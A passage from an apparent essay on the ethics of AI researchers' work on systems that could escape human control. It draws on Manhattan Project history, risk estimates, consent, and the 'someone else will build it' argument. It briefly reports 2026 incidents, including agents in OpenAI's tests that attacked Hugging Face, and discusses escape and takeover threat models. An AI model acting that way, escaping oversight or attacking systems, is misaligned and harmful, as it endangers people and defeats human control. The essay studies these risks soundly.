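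Other people give lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists in AI risk gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting political and economic events, gave 0.38 per cent. But the superforecasters also gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two systems did so in July 2025.

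Some of the people closest to the work have given the most alarming figures. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, several researchers publicly agreed with him. Nautilus quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, as putting the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system with what people want. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone would die because of superintelligence at about 50 per cent, mostly through actions in the next few to ten years. He did not expect to be able to move his estimate below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent before the outcome was known.

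These estimates are judgments. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that neither of the two good ways to get a probability works here, and they called such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". An insurer can count how many similar houses burned down last year, but there are no past cases of superintelligent machines to count. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no theory predicts what a future neural network will do.

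Breaking the question into steps makes a judgment easier to check but does not turn it into a calculation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the route to disaster into six steps, beginning with whether people could build suitable systems by then, and gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

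0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of each step to get about 5 per cent, and later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. If every factor were a quarter lower, the result would be about 0.9 per cent. The physicists could assume the worst about each unknown quantity and still find that a fire in the atmosphere would go out, whereas the same approach would have given Carlsmith a probability of 1.

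The first half of premise 4 still holds, because people can foresee a danger without being able to measure it. Someone who thinks her company's work has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone has foreseen that danger, however she arrived at the figure. By Feinberg's definition, she cannot be merely negligent. She is reckless unless she has a good enough reason to take part in creating that risk, perhaps that her own job is to reduce it.

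### Seven thousand deaths and 82 million

A disaster's expected deaths are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and about 8.2 billion are alive now. The table's 1 per cent is only an illustration, well below the medians in the AI Impacts survey.

| Chance that everyone dies | People alive | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 million (one version of Compton's figure) | 2.3 billion | about 770 |
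| 3 in a million (the other version) | 2.3 billion | about 7,000 |
| 1 per cent | 8.2 billion | 82 million |
| 10 per cent (Hubinger gave a higher figure) | 8.2 billion | 820 million |

Anyone who objects to an act that is sure to kill 7,000 people has some reason to object to Compton's limit too. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, the expected number of deaths is higher than most estimates of the death toll of the Second World War.

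The figure of 82 million deaths is an average. Either 8.2 billion people would die or none would, and many people care about that difference. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate this with bets that are each worth 4.5 on average. One is a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1, and another is a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Hardly anyone who would accept the first would accept the second. They note that most people are at least somewhat averse to risk. For such people, a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying may be worse than a certain 82 million deaths. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

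### Consent and fairness

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent risk of killing himself, his passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver at least asks first, whereas nobody asked the public before the Trinity test. Bunk, in *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?*, supposes that ordinary people would not agree to an experiment that had even a very small chance of destroying the world.

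Nobody can insist on consent for every risk, however. If each person could veto any risk to herself, one resident could ban cars from the street. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more practical rule, that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from roads, ambulances and deliveries.

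AI development probably does not meet this condition. If an AI company caused human extinction, a farmer in Niger who has never used a chatbot would die along with its shareholders, though he has no share of its profits or say in its decisions. He might still gain more than they do if AI produced an effective, inexpensive malaria vaccine. That depends on who gets the benefits, which people can change, but no one could compensate him for a disaster that kills everyone. The English mill owner in *Rylands v Fletcher* kept his reservoir at his own peril because a court could make him pay, whereas scientists who risk an irreversible catastrophe do so, as Johnson observes, at everyone's peril.

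The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that no benefit could ever justify gambling with the existence of humanity. He accepted that people gamble with each other's interests all the time, because almost anything they do affects someone else. He also thought that a person may perhaps choose to risk her own life, but that humanity has no right to commit suicide, and that future people cannot agree to give up their chance of existing. He allowed a statesman to risk his nation's whole future to save it from something worse, but not to improve a life that was already tolerable.

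Compton was even stricter, since he thought Nazi rule would be better than too high a risk of ending humanity. Germany had surrendered by the time of the Trinity test, so any risk the test carried no longer served to keep Hitler from winning. AI developers mostly appeal to hopes of curing diseases and ending poverty. For people who will otherwise die young, that may be a rescue rather than just an improvement, but humanity as a whole can survive without it. Jonas's rule would allow the gamble only if humanity needed advanced AI to escape some other disaster. I. J. Good claimed such a need when he wrote that survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine.

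The physicists had no more consent than AI researchers have. They did have better grounds for thinking that there was nothing to consent to.

### Whether a guess can create a duty

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against these probabilities is mainly about governments. A state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can accept, and one expert's hunch is not one. But a researcher deciding how to do her own work does not restrict anyone else's freedom. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a gun is loaded, it would be wrong for her to point it at someone and pull the trigger, even if she cannot justify the figure to a sceptic.

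The objection does protect her colleagues to some extent. A colleague who has looked at the evidence and honestly puts the danger at 1 in 10,000 does not have to act as if Hubinger's guess were true, but she does have to take seriously that he knows the work well and may be right. His figure is at least 10 per cent, so if she thinks there is even a one in ten chance that it is better than hers, the weighted average of the two is at least 1 per cent. Johnson, like Lev and Keren, thinks scientists tend to misjudge the risks of their own experiments, and researchers who own shares in their company may be especially prone to this.

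### When a chance is too small to matter

If a tiny chance of a vast harm is enough to forbid something, almost everything is forbidden. Someone can always imagine how a new vaccine, or a decision not to develop it, could lead to human extinction. Jonas is open to this objection because he wanted people to treat a doubtful but possible catastrophe of this kind as if it were certain.

The physicist Percy Bridgman came close to the same position. Before the American underwater bomb test of 1946, he wrote to Bethe asking whether the explosion might ignite the sea. Bridgman admitted he was no expert on nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He also feared that if the public learned that scientists had been careless, it might turn against science altogether. A year later, in an essay that Heather Douglas criticises,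 he argued that scientists must accept no handicaps in their search for understanding.

Clatterbuck and colleagues note that some people simply ignore very small probabilities. This saves them from having to worry about every imaginable disaster, but it goes wrong when people take the same small risk repeatedly. If each of 7,000 experiments has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the world, the chance that at least one of them does so is

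1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁷⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

A better filter is whether anyone can describe how the disaster would happen in enough detail for others to check. Teller could, and Bethe checked his account and dismissed the danger. Researchers can also describe how an AI might escape, and the incidents of 2026 showed parts of this mechanism at work. The danger is therefore not merely imagined, and few of the researchers who worry about it think its probability is tiny.

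### What delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that a superintelligent system might learn to cure. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building such a system is less like playing Russian roulette than like having a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest example, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they might live about 1,400 years. Building it would then increase their average life expectancy as long as the probability *P* that it kills everyone satisfies

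(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any *P* below about 97 per cent.

That figure only compares building the system now with never building it, so it does not show that developers should hurry. Waiting until the system is safer may be better than either. Suppose AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would lead to about 60 million deaths, or 0.7 per cent of the world's population. If the chance of extinction is fairly small to begin with, waiting a year would save more lives than were lost if it lowered that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pause briefly before putting it to full use. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

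He also deliberately leaves future generations out of these models. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The harm from delay is therefore a strong objection to a permanent ban if only people alive today matter, but a very weak one if future people matter as much.

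The benefits are speculative too. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) doubts that general intelligence helps a species to survive, since horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it. That matters little to someone with cancer, who wants a cure more than she wants her species to last that long. But a surgeon would need her consent to perform Bostrom's operation, and her healthy neighbour could refuse it. AI developers would expose them both to the risk without giving either a choice. A 75-year-old with heart disease might reasonably accept a 10 per cent risk that his 10-year-old granddaughter should not have to share.

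Waiting saves lives only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. If one company stopped for a year by itself, its competitors might use that year to build the same system with less care.

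## If I do not build it, someone else will

Physicists who feared the bomb said that if they stopped working on it, others would build it anyway. Many AI researchers now give the same reason for continuing their own work. If they are right, they could foresee a system escaping human control and still be unable to prevent it. The second half of premise 4, that researchers can do something about the danger, would then be false.

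### No difference, or a change for the worse

People use this excuse to make two claims. The weaker one, called replaceability, is that refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the same work. The stronger one is that refusing makes things worse because the work will go to someone less careful.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams described George, who has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague makes two arguments for taking it: the laboratory will carry on without George, and the post would otherwise go to a man with no scruples who would push the research along faster. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, would apparently have to tell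 George to take the job.

Williams thought George could be right to refuse. He wrote that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do", and argued that we lose our integrity if we drop our deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that useful. But he also thought other considerations could outweigh integrity. In a companion story, a traveller can save 19 captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought he should probably do it. An AI researcher who could lower the risk of human extinction by taking a job would have a much stronger reason to take it than George had.

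The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined 100 armed bandits who come upon 100 villagers eating lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's plate, each has plainly harmed someone. Suppose instead that every plate holds 100 beans and each bandit takes one bean from each plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no single bandit has made a difference that any villager would notice. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a fraction of the total harm.

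The bean example shows why it is wrong to say that one researcher's contribution is too small to matter, but it does not refute the argument that someone else would do the work anyway. If another bandit were waiting to take what the first left, the first bandit's refusal would not save anyone's lunch. He would then need another reason to refuse, such as the example it would set for the other bandits.

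The argument that someone else would have built a system is a poor defence against blame for harm the system has already caused. A contract killer is still guilty even if his client could have hired someone else. The argument has more force against a duty to prevent future harm, since people who cannot prevent a harm have no duty to prevent it.

### What replacement does to the numbers

Suppose a researcher's work would add *d* to the probability that AI kills everyone. If she refuses, someone takes her place with probability *r*, and that person's work adds *d*′. By refusing, she lowers the probability of disaster by

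*d* − *r* × *d*′

If *r* is 1 and *d*′ equals *d*, the result is zero and she is perfectly replaceable. But suppose the chance that someone replaces her is 95 per cent, and that either of them would add 0.01 percentage points of risk. (A total danger of 10 per cent, spread evenly over 1,000 researchers, would give that figure.) With 8.2 billion people alive, the work leads to 820,000 expected deaths. Her refusal prevents 5 per cent of them:

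0.05 × 0.0001 × 8.2 billion = 41,000

These figures are invented, but they show that a high chance of replacement does not make refusing pointless when the stakes are this high.

The same discount applies to the good her work might do. If another researcher would probably have made the same contribution to a cure for cancer, she cannot count the whole contribution in her favour. Replaceability shrinks the public harm and benefit in the same proportion, but it does not shrink her private gains, such as her salary and the pleasure of the work. If the work would be wrong were she irreplaceable, being replaceable could make it right only if those private gains justified 41,000 expected deaths.

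The bolder claim, that refusing makes things worse, holds up better. When *r* is 0.95, it is true if the replacement would add more than 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, times as much risk as she would. A replacement who added 6 per cent more risk would be enough. Nobody can reliably estimate a difference that small, and a researcher who wants the job will find it easy to believe that the next candidate is at least that much worse.

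The next candidate may also be less dangerous because they are less good at the work. A company that pays a researcher millions of dollars a year presumably does not think it could quickly hire someone as good. If her job is to make models more capable, a slower replacement adds less risk, so the most talented researchers have the least right to call themselves replaceable. For a safety specialist whose work lowers the risk, *d* is negative, and the better she is, the more harm she does by staying away.

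### The race against Germany

In *Why would anyone build it?*, the law professor Roberto Tallarita (2026) uses Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to examine why the bomb's makers kept going. He thinks their reasons sound eerily like those of AI developers. One was a sense that nobody could stop the bomb from being built. James Chadwick, the British physicist who had discovered the neutron, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would eventually build one. He started taking sleeping pills, and said 28 years later that he did not think he had missed a night since. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

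Another reason was that the enemy would build it. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists in Birmingham, wrote a secret memorandum to the British government. They pointed out that the bomb would probably kill many civilians, which might make it "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". But Germany might be developing one, and no shelter would protect people against it. They argued that the most effective reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon.

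George would replace the zealous chemist, but a British bomb would exist alongside any German one. Frisch and Peierls hoped it would keep Germany from using its own. Their argument justified building a bomb only as long as Germany might build one too.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had worked under Chadwick in Liverpool, joined the project for much the same reason. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that Chadwick told him in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat left the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Colleagues who stayed told him they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, that it might save American lives in the war against Japan, or that leaving might damage their careers. The Trinity test came less than seven months later, and there is no sign that his departure delayed it. He had agreed to keep his reasons to himself,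 so he could not persuade anyone to follow him.

Germany had dropped out of the race long before Rotblat heard about it. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Hitler decided against a bomb programme in June 1942 for practical reasons, though Scientific American dates the end of the German effort to 1944, and German physicists continued reactor experiments into 1945. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that the United States had spent \$1.83 billion on the bomb by the end of August 1945, all but \$15 million of it in the project's last three years. About 99 per cent of the money was therefore spent after Hitler's decision. American scientists could not have known about that decision in 1942, but a researcher who relies on "someone else will" has to keep checking whether it is still true, and Rotblat was nearly alone in acting when it no longer was.

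Doing dangerous work can create the competitors that researchers later cite to justify it. The Soviet Union built a bomb partly because the Americans had built one first. Ord describes how governments hesitated to invest because nobody knew whether a bomb was feasible at a reasonable cost. The bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards.

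### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard tried to persuade physicists not to publish, so that the Germans would not learn how to build a bomb. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had his patent transferred to the British Navy to keep it secret. When he heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he guessed that Enrico Fermi in the United States and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France would soon see that a chain reaction might be possible. A bad cold delayed him, and by the time he recovered, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer had all seen it, within about a week.

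Szilard persuaded Fermi to keep quiet but could not persuade Joliot-Curie's team in France, which published on 18 March and again on 22 April. The second paper reported that a splitting atom released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. German officials held a secret meeting on the subject on 29 April and started a project immediately afterwards. Several laboratories were close to the same result, so any one of them could make the others' silence useless by publishing.

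Szilard's second attempt to keep research secret went better. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons, and in 1940 Fermi found that very pure graphite would work. Szilard persuaded him to withhold the result, and also stopped another physicist, Louis Turner, from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. German scientists tested graphite themselves, probably using impure samples, and wrongly concluded that it would not work. They never discovered the mistake and relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

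At most, Szilard's secrecy denied the Germans one good chance to correct an error about graphite that slowed them down. The evidence is too weak to conclude that it stopped their bomb. Soviet physicists published correct values for graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and apparently nobody in Germany noticed. The Germans might have overlooked Fermi's paper too, though his name would have attracted more attention. They also arranged their uranium inefficiently until February 1945, and their government never gave them anything like the American budget. They had the idea of using plutonium by July 1940, without Turner's help. Soviet scientists even learned something from the secrecy, because they noticed that famous physicists had stopped publishing and guessed what they were doing.

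The episode is more damaging to replaceability as a general rule. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) observes that scientists in six countries independently saw that a bomb might be possible, and calls the bomb truly inevitable. The idea may have been inevitable, but many of the steps from the idea to the weapon were not. German scientists failed to get the graphite measurement right throughout the war, though it should not have been very hard. American scientists spent two years on a version of the uranium bomb that would have fizzled, until the British told them so. A researcher who assumes others will soon find whatever she finds is often wrong, even about easy things.

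Individual scientists had the most influence early in the bomb's development. The official in charge of the American programme filed away an important British report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, then told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence what the report had found. Their lobbying led to the full-scale project. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence, whereas Posner stresses how powerless they felt. Each view fits a different period. Oliphant and Szilard could change events because few people knew the physics and governments had hardly started. By the time Rotblat left, the project employed more than 100,000 people and was almost finished.

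### Three replies to the charge of futility

Thomas Douglas considers the claim that scientists need not think about how people will use their work because acting on their conclusions would be futile. He first replies that scientists can sometimes delay research. Anyone who had signed up to the bird-flu pause could have broken it, so those who kept to it held up the research by as much as a year. A delay of months or years may give governments time to prepare rules or defences. He also replies that discoveries build on each other, so a slight delay in one area may lead to many further delays elsewhere.

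Douglas admits that he is not qualified to judge the facts behind these arguments. A complication in AI is that safety researchers often need to study the latest models, so delaying those models also delays some of the work that might make them safe. How much that matters depends on how much safety research can be done on existing models.

The remaining reply would apply even if refusing had no effect. One person's flights do not noticeably warm the planet, but many people think she has a reason to fly less, because otherwise she joins a group whose members together do wrong. A scientist may similarly have a reason not to join a group that wrongfully makes a disaster possible. This is close to Williams's point about George, and it is a good reason to refuse when a researcher would only add to the group's output. It is less clear whether this reason applies to someone who would join to make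 the group more careful.

### Careful people at the frontier

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that "if I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He was right to call it an excuse, and it is weaker for him than for most people. He kept working on neural networks through years when most AI researchers thought they were a dead end, so it might have taken a long time for somebody else to do what he did.

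The founders of today's leading AI companies have usually made the bolder claim. Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* recounts that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman then planned OpenAI to be safer than DeepMind, and people who thought OpenAI was not safe enough left to start Anthropic. Each group could argue that the technology was coming anyway and should be in careful hands, but the result was three competing companies instead of one.

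Whether a careful newcomer reduces the risk depends on how much its arrival makes everyone hurry. Suppose a careless company, working alone, would have a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A careful rival with a 10 per cent chance then joins in and is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk falls to the average of the two, 15 per cent. But if competition makes both companies cut corners and adds 5 percentage points to each one's risk, the average is 20 per cent again. If it adds more than 5 points to each, the newcomer has increased the overall risk.

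In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith defended his decision to join the frontier developer in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He still put the danger to humanity at 10 per cent or more, and thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He didn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justified the risk. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it instead, and noted that people can use this justification badly, for example because they want to be part of the action.

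Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation with more authority than an outsider. But he is wary of counting on it to do these things when they would cost it a great deal of money. He considers separately whether he himself should work there. Someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to make it more effective at what it already does, but their particular work may still be good. This is plausible for safety specialists, but a much weaker defence for an engineer whose job is to make the next model more capable.

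Carlsmith considers the reply that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would do better if all stopped. Perhaps each company should then act as it wants every company to act. He answers that some competitors say they will continue regardless, so one company's restraint would not influence them. He still thinks Anthropic may at some point have to drop out of the race alone to do the right thing, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

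In autumn 2026 the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz argued about whether careful developers should stop at once, whatever their competitors do. Mowshowitz sets out the dispute in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), where SURA is Alexander's abbreviation of "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander supports a worldwide pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, the outcome will depend on who is building the systems, and if careful developers stop, they will not be among the builders. Mowshowitz considers the doubt about a worldwide pause Alexander's strongest point. He accepts that if every careful developer stopped, the chances of success without a pause would suffer, but denies that this obviously follows when only one or a few people stop. He also flatly rejects the idea that doing something evil is fine because somebody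 else would do it.

Mowshowitz adds that people who resign from AI companies and warn the public obviously help make the case for a pause. In *AI #189* (October 2026) he describes resignations and testimony as part of a "preference cascade", in which people say publicly what they had kept private once they see others do so. If he is right, a researcher's refusal can matter even if the company replaces her immediately. No one knows how much it reduces the risk. But Rotblat lost this kind of influence by staying silent, whereas several researchers spoke up after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic.

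### A pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic wrote a version of the "someone else will" argument into its rules in February 2026. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #160* that the new policy went back on Anthropic's promises. Carlsmith had already warned that companies' power to revise such policies limits how far anyone can rely on them.

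The new condition has some logic, because a company that is behind and pauses may lose its influence without slowing anybody else down, while one that is far ahead has time to work on safety. But if every company adopts the same rule, at most one can have a significant lead. In a close race none does, so nobody pauses, even if all of them would have preferred to. A company that would lose money by pausing also has a motive to decide that its lead is too small.

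OpenAI has a similar escape clause. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to allow for relaxing its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The least careful company could then lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI did pause its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security, so competition has not ruled out restraint altogether. But according to Rodriguez, the company later released the model Astra even though outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

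### When the winner may lose control too

The race with Germany was a strong reason to build the bomb because it mattered enormously who had one. The bomb would obey whoever owned it. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) argues that superintelligent systems would not be tools of this kind, because they could pursue their own objectives outside human control. Max Tegmark put it more bluntly in a remark quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026): "An AGI race is a suicide race." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.)

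Tegmark's phrase is too strong if the winner has a fair chance of staying in control. Suppose that whoever wins loses control with probability *p*, and that losing control kills everyone. Suppose also that a rival's victory, if the rival stays in control, would be a fraction *f* as bad as extinction. If racing raises our side's chance of winning by *w*, it is worthwhile only if the extra risk of extinction that it creates is less than roughly

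*w* × (1 − *p*) × *f*

With *w* = 0.3, *p* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.1, the limit is 2.7 percentage points. If *p* is 0.5, the limit falls to 1.5 points, and if the winner is certain to lose control, winning is worth nothing. For the bomb, *p* was close to zero, so the Allies would have had nearly the full advantage of winning. Compton would have insisted on a small *f*, since he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run too high a risk of ending humanity.

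So the race excuse is weaker for AI than it was for the bomb, but it does not disappear. If one side is much more careful than the other, a win for that side also lowers *p*. And if people manage to control a superintelligent system, whoever controls it might have more power than any dictator has ever had.

The argument also depends on there being a real race. Mint's newspaper column *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* (2026) contrasts the Manhattan Project, which was under wartime pressure, with AI companies, which are not. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports evidence that talk of a race with China may rest on misconceptions about China's goals. American technology companies have used that talk since 2018 to resist regulation. The claim could still be true, but because the companies benefit from it, it should be backed by better evidence than the physicists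 had about Germany. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and another among a handful of companies. Even if the first is partly a myth, the companies' rivalry is real enough to put pressure on all of them.

If the winner may lose control of the system, however, rivals have a selfish reason to stop. Frisch and Peierls could not expect Germany to give up the bomb for fear that a German bomb would destroy Berlin, but an AI developer who believes his own system might kill everyone, including him, loses nothing by stopping if others stop too. The people most likely to continue are those who do not believe this, so a researcher who understands the danger may do more good by convincing them than by trying to build the system first.

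## What the duty would require, and of whom

The duty might require persuading a rival company to stop, which the head of a company can do far more easily than one of its engineers. How much the duty requires of each depends on why they have it.

### Four grounds for a special duty

Suppose a factory owner stores chlorine next to a school. He has to make it safe because he created the danger. A chemist who drives past and notices a leaking valve has to tell someone, because she knows about the danger and the teachers don't. A nearby firefighter with breathing equipment has to help because he can. And the owner's business partner, who has never seen the place, ought to help pay for safer storage because he profits from the cheap storage.

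How much someone must sacrifice to address a danger depends on whether they caused it, know of it, can reduce it or profit from it. The chemist has done enough once somebody competent knows about the leak, and the firefighter may hold back if he would probably die. The owner has to move the chlorine even if that bankrupts him, because nobody is entitled to stay in business by endangering children.

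The table applies the four grounds to people who might contribute to an escape from human control.

| | Causes the risk | Knows of it | Can reduce it | Profits from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a frontier developer | Yes, by deciding what to train | Yes | A great deal, though rivals and investors limit it | Usually heavily |
| Engineer training frontier models | Yes, as one of many | Yes, often in detail | A little alone, more with colleagues | Often, through pay and shares |
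| Safety researcher at the same company | Only if the work helps a dangerous project go ahead | Yes, often best of all | Yes, but seldom has the authority to stop a project | Often, through pay and shares |
| Academic whose methods the company uses | Distantly | Sometimes | Very little after publication | Usually little |

The head of the company has a duty on every ground. In January 2026 Anthropic's head, Amodei, published a 38-page essay warning that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Quartz reads the essay partly as a positioning statement by a man whose company is competing for the trillions of dollars he describes as a trap. His financial interest doesn't make the warning false, and having published it, he could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger.

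Causing a risk and knowing about it do little to set AI researchers apart, because nuclear scientists did both. Profit distinguishes them more, since Manhattan Project physicists drew salaries but had no ownership stake in the bomb. The possibility that a system could escape human control bears mainly on researchers' ability to reduce the risk, because only precautions taken before an escape would help.

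### How 272 experts divided the responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence about whom experts hold responsible. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's anonymous answers and reasons. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, but except when naming their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they knew about.

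For each risk, the experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies got a median of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Members of the public and others affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. The developers' rating met this test for most risks, particularly those involving misuse and the safety of AI systems.

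The risk closest to escape from human control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which belongs to the safety group. The 125 experts who reported expertise in it put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17 per cent on average if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 9 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than \$100 billion in losses or something comparably bad. One expert wrote that governments had a main share of the responsibility for this risk because only they could defuse the race between developers and impose strong safety requirements.

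These ratings support holding developers responsible, but they do not show why. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating, so a 5 might mean that developers cause the risk or that they are best able to reduce it. "Developer" also means a company here. MIT's page on the study's categories, *AI Developer (General-Purpose AI)*, gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples, and a high rating for companies like these does not show what one of their engineers owes.

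The panel was not representative of the AI field. Some members nominated themselves, and specialists in AI risk are probably more worried than other people in the field. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, only nine worked at a frontier AI company. Even a perfect sample could not settle who is responsible, because disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The panel was also not asked to compare AI developers with nuclear scientists.

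In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), one of the researchers, Peter Slattery, says that the people best placed to reduce the risks are not the ones most likely to suffer from them. He thinks laws and treaties may therefore be necessary. His point about who suffers holds for fraud or lost jobs, but less so for an escape that kills everyone, including the developers.

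### Duties without power

*From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that AI researchers often lack the institutional power to influence how others deploy their work, and that efforts to make them more aware of harmful uses overlook this more basic problem. The paper calls the mismatch between researchers' responsibility and their control a "dual-use agency gap" and attributes it to the growing distance between where people do AI research and where others use it. For example, a student who improves a method for tracking objects in video cannot stop an army from using it in a drone.

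The paper is about military and surveillance uses, but the distance is much shorter when the danger is escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in OpenAI's tests, so the people who had trained them worked for the company that could have switched them off. Grasso, in *Upstream Dual-Use*, puts more weight on early choices. He suggests the trouble starts with how researchers design, train and validate a system, because these choices give it the authority that leads institutions to rely on it. If so, the student has some influence before she publishes, even if she has none afterwards.

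People who work closely on a system may still have little say in what happens to it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that people who work on AI often have genuine ethical commitments, but that their professions and institutions lead them to act on some concerns and to narrow or postpone others. For example, an engineer might report a weakness in a sandbox and hear that her team will look at it after the launch, so her report has not yet made the sandbox any safer.

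Employees have more power when they act together. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The OpenAI employees showed that a frontier developer can't easily ignore its staff, although they were not asking for more caution. An engineer therefore can't know that she has little power unless she has asked her colleagues what they think.

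### Warning the public

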